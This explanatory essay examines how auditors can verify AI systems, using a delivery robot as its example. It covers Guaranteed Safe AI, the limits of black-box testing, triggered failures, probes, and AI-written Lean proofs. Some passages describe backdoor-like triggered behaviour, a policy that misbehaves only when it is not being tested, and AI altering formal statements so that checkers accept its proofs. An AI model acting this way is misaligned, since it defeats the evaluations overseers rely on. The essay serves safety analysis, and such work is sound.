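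The boundary between an agent and the world is often easier to prove things about than the agent itself. A gatekeeper that refuses every payment above €50 enforces that limit whatever computation led to the request. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a similar arrangement in which an advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. Each check then has to look only about two steps ahead. The paper also suggests approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down unless it passes verification again. But a boundary like this controls only what its rule covers, so the gatekeeper will approve 200 payments of €49 even if together they amount to fraud.

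Other impossibility results depend on very strict definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human capability. They prove that the three are incompatible. A delivery robot doesn't have to match people at everything, so this result doesn't apply to its audit.

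### Behaviour that appears only in use

An auditor with black-box access can run a policy and see what it does. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the network's intermediate computations. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies policies that behave exactly like a safe one unless a trigger condition holds. The trigger has probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use, where $\delta$ may be far larger than $\varepsilon$.

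One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contained hardly any snow. Suppose the delivery robot's policy fails in snow, that snow fell on one test trip in a million, and that a northern city has snow on half its winter trips. The probability that 100,000 independent test trips include no snow is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx0.905,$$

so the test misses the fault about 90% of the time.

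| Test trips | Probability of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |

If the company then sends 1,000 robots to the city and each makes 20 trips a day, they will make about 10,000 trips in snow on the first day. A test of 100,000 trips with no failures puts the failure rate below 0.003%, but snow is 500,000 times as common in the city as in the test. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit far above 100%, so the test doesn't limit the failure rate in the city.

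Better statistics can't repair this. Compare a safe policy with one that does harm on every snowy trip, so that their true rates of harm in the city are 0 and 0.5. If the test contains no snow, both policies produce the same record. The auditor must then give the same estimate for both, and it will be wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. With $m$ tests and a difference $L$ between the harm with and without the trigger, Srivastava proves that for at least one of two such policies the average error of any estimate is at least

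$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

In the snow example this is 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

An auditor who thinks of snow can test in snow, so Srivastava also considers a trigger scattered over the inputs as if at random. Every test then has the same small chance of hitting the trigger, however the auditor chooses the tests. With $m$ tests, the chance of finding it is at most $m\varepsilon$, or 10% for the numbers above. But Srivastava also proves that such a trigger is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so it does little harm by accident.

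Tests therefore mislead most when nobody thought of the condition, or when someone knows the trigger and can produce it at will. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some deliberately planted behaviours can't be found by inspection. Users without inside knowledge also search for triggers. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT was evaluated in detail for months, and that users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. If a policy can recognise that it is being tested, it may also break a constraint only when it isn't being tested. Then $\varepsilon$ is zero and no number of tests will reveal the violation.

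Srivastava's bounds cover the worst policies anyone could construct, and Srivastava makes clear that they don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The bounds also assume that there is no sign of the problem outside the trigger. But a robot that fails in snow might hesitate on wet leaves too, and an auditor could notice that.

Access to the weights can make the trigger's rarity irrelevant. A verifier searches a whole region of inputs, so it can find a failure that random tests would hit once in a million attempts. But this works only if the network is small enough and the region includes the trigger. For larger networks, an auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations and reports whether the trigger is active. If the probe detects a share $\alpha_1$ of the triggers, correctly passes a share $\alpha_0$ of everything else, and fires on a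 share $q$ of the inputs in use, then the trigger's true frequency is

$$p=\frac{q-(1-\alpha_0)}{\alpha_0+\alpha_1-1}.$$

If a probe is right on 90% of trips with the trigger and 90% of trips without it, and it fires on 14% of all trips, then the trigger is present on an estimated 5% of them. But the auditor needs known examples of the trigger to measure those accuracies, and nobody has examples of a condition nobody has thought of.

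The trigger's frequency also doesn't show how much harm the trigger causes. Srivastava gives a formula for estimating this harm despite the probe's mistakes, but the formula isn't valid in general. For this probe and a trigger that always causes harm, it gives an average harm of 0.36, when the correct value is 1.

Training data can show which conditions the policy had little chance to learn. If only a dozen of a million training images contain snow, the auditor knows to ask for tests in snow before the robot is used where it snows. But the data can't prove where the policy will fail. The policy may have learned to cope with snow anyway, and it may fail in conditions that were common in training.

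Deployment logs show how often each condition occurs in real use. If auditors can also observe the harm on a random sample of trips, about 740 trips are enough to estimate the average rate of harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Auditors don't need a probe or a guess about the trigger to make this estimate. But they can collect this evidence only after the robot is operating around the public, so a cautious company would start with a few robots, each with a human escort who can stop it.

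### A proof of the wrong constraint

An auditor with full access and unlimited computing power would still face the problem of specification:

1. A proof shows that a policy satisfies a written constraint in a written model of the world.
2. What people want from the robot is not written in mathematics.
3. A proof can relate only things that are, so no proof can show that the constraint is the one people want.

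A proof can establish that a policy complies with a learned constraint, but not that the constraint is adequate. CoCoRL's theorem proves that certain policies meet the intended constraint, but it assumes that the demonstrators were safe and that the recorded features capture the harm. People have to judge whether those assumptions are true.

Dalrymple and colleagues' Guaranteed Safe AI is the best-known attempt to build safety on proofs anyway. They compare AI with bridges: about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They grade the three parts of their proposal, the world model, the safety specification and the verifier, by how much safety each would provide:

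| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: logic in which neural networks define some of the terms | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
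| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A rule such as "never enter on red" has a level 4 specification if a network decides what counts as red. A latent safety filter has a level 1 world model, and even a level 9 proof about the filter is subject to that model's errors. Dalrymple and colleagues bound the effect of such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps stays safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, this lower bound is only 37% after 1,000 steps.

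Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Another critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, cites the Perseverance lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but no guarantee that it would land safely on Mars.

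The defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and that may be enough for the proof. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

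These replies are convincing where the assumptions concern measurable physical quantities, such as a minimum braking force. They are weaker where people disagree about which quantities matter. For example, some advocates want DNA synthesis machines to make only sequences that are provably safe for people, but Hatfield-Dodds considers such proofs far beyond current biology. The more modest check proposed in the defence is whether a virus could enter human cells at all, which would admittedly also block some useful gene therapies. But this check covers only one route to harm, and someone must still specify which routes to check.

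Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the AI's model might be one that nobody can read or audit. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, which can happen without a plan.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears. The defence recommends the approach for scientifically well-understood systems, such as power grids and supply chains, and concedes that it suits chatbots poorly, because formally specifying safety for natural language seems intractable.

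### When AI writes the proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over most of the specialised work of proving. By late 2026 it had done so for a good deal of mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

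This weakens the argument from cost. A developer who replaces the robot's policy every month could have an AI write a new proof each time, and the auditor would only have to run the checker. Checkers can have faults too, and Lean has had a soundness bug. But de Moura explains that Lean's proofs depend on a small trusted core and that other programs can check them independently.

A checked proof still proves only the statement given to the checker. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but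 a reader could wrongly take "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the main result."

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding any proof of a correct formal statement that Lean accepts and translating a whole text into Lean without changing its meaning. Lean can check success at the first task but not at the second, so an AI can get a translation accepted by changing what the text says. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that the Lean proof there doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. Like Rice's theorem, this result is about the general case, so it doesn't rule out translating a single page of constraints correctly, which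 may be all an auditor needs.

People who write formal proofs have noticed the same shift in where the difficulty lies. In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at Galois, a formal methods company, writes that the most frustrating problems with Lean tended to come from an earlier choice of definition that turned out to be wrong and forced a redesign, and rarely from proving a single theorem.

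A wrong definition could make a proof about the delivery robot worthless. Suppose the developer asks an AI to prove that the robot never touches anyone on trips where pedestrians move at up to 3 m/s, but the formal version mistakenly covers only trips where each pedestrian moves both slower and faster than 3 m/s. No such trip exists, so the statement is true of every policy, including one that always drives forward, and Lean will accept the proof.

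Proofs that take little effort to produce make mistakes like this easier to catch. The auditor can ask for one proof that at least one ordinary trip meets the conditions, and another that the policy that always drives forward violates the constraint. The auditor should also settle the formal statement before the AI starts work, so that the AI can't make its task easier by changing the statement.

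AI can also help write constraints and models, for example by suggesting cases that a draft handles badly. Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI still want human experts to write the world models with the AI's assistance, because an AI that wrote them alone could introduce errors, by accident or on purpose. However good the AI is at writing proofs, someone still has to measure how well the robot's brakes work on wet leaves.

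Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Two people could write the robot's constraint independently, and an AI could then either prove the versions equivalent or describe a trip that one allows and the other forbids. This would reveal anything only one of them had remembered. But if both had written only about contact between the robot and a person, both versions would count the accident in Tallinn as safe.
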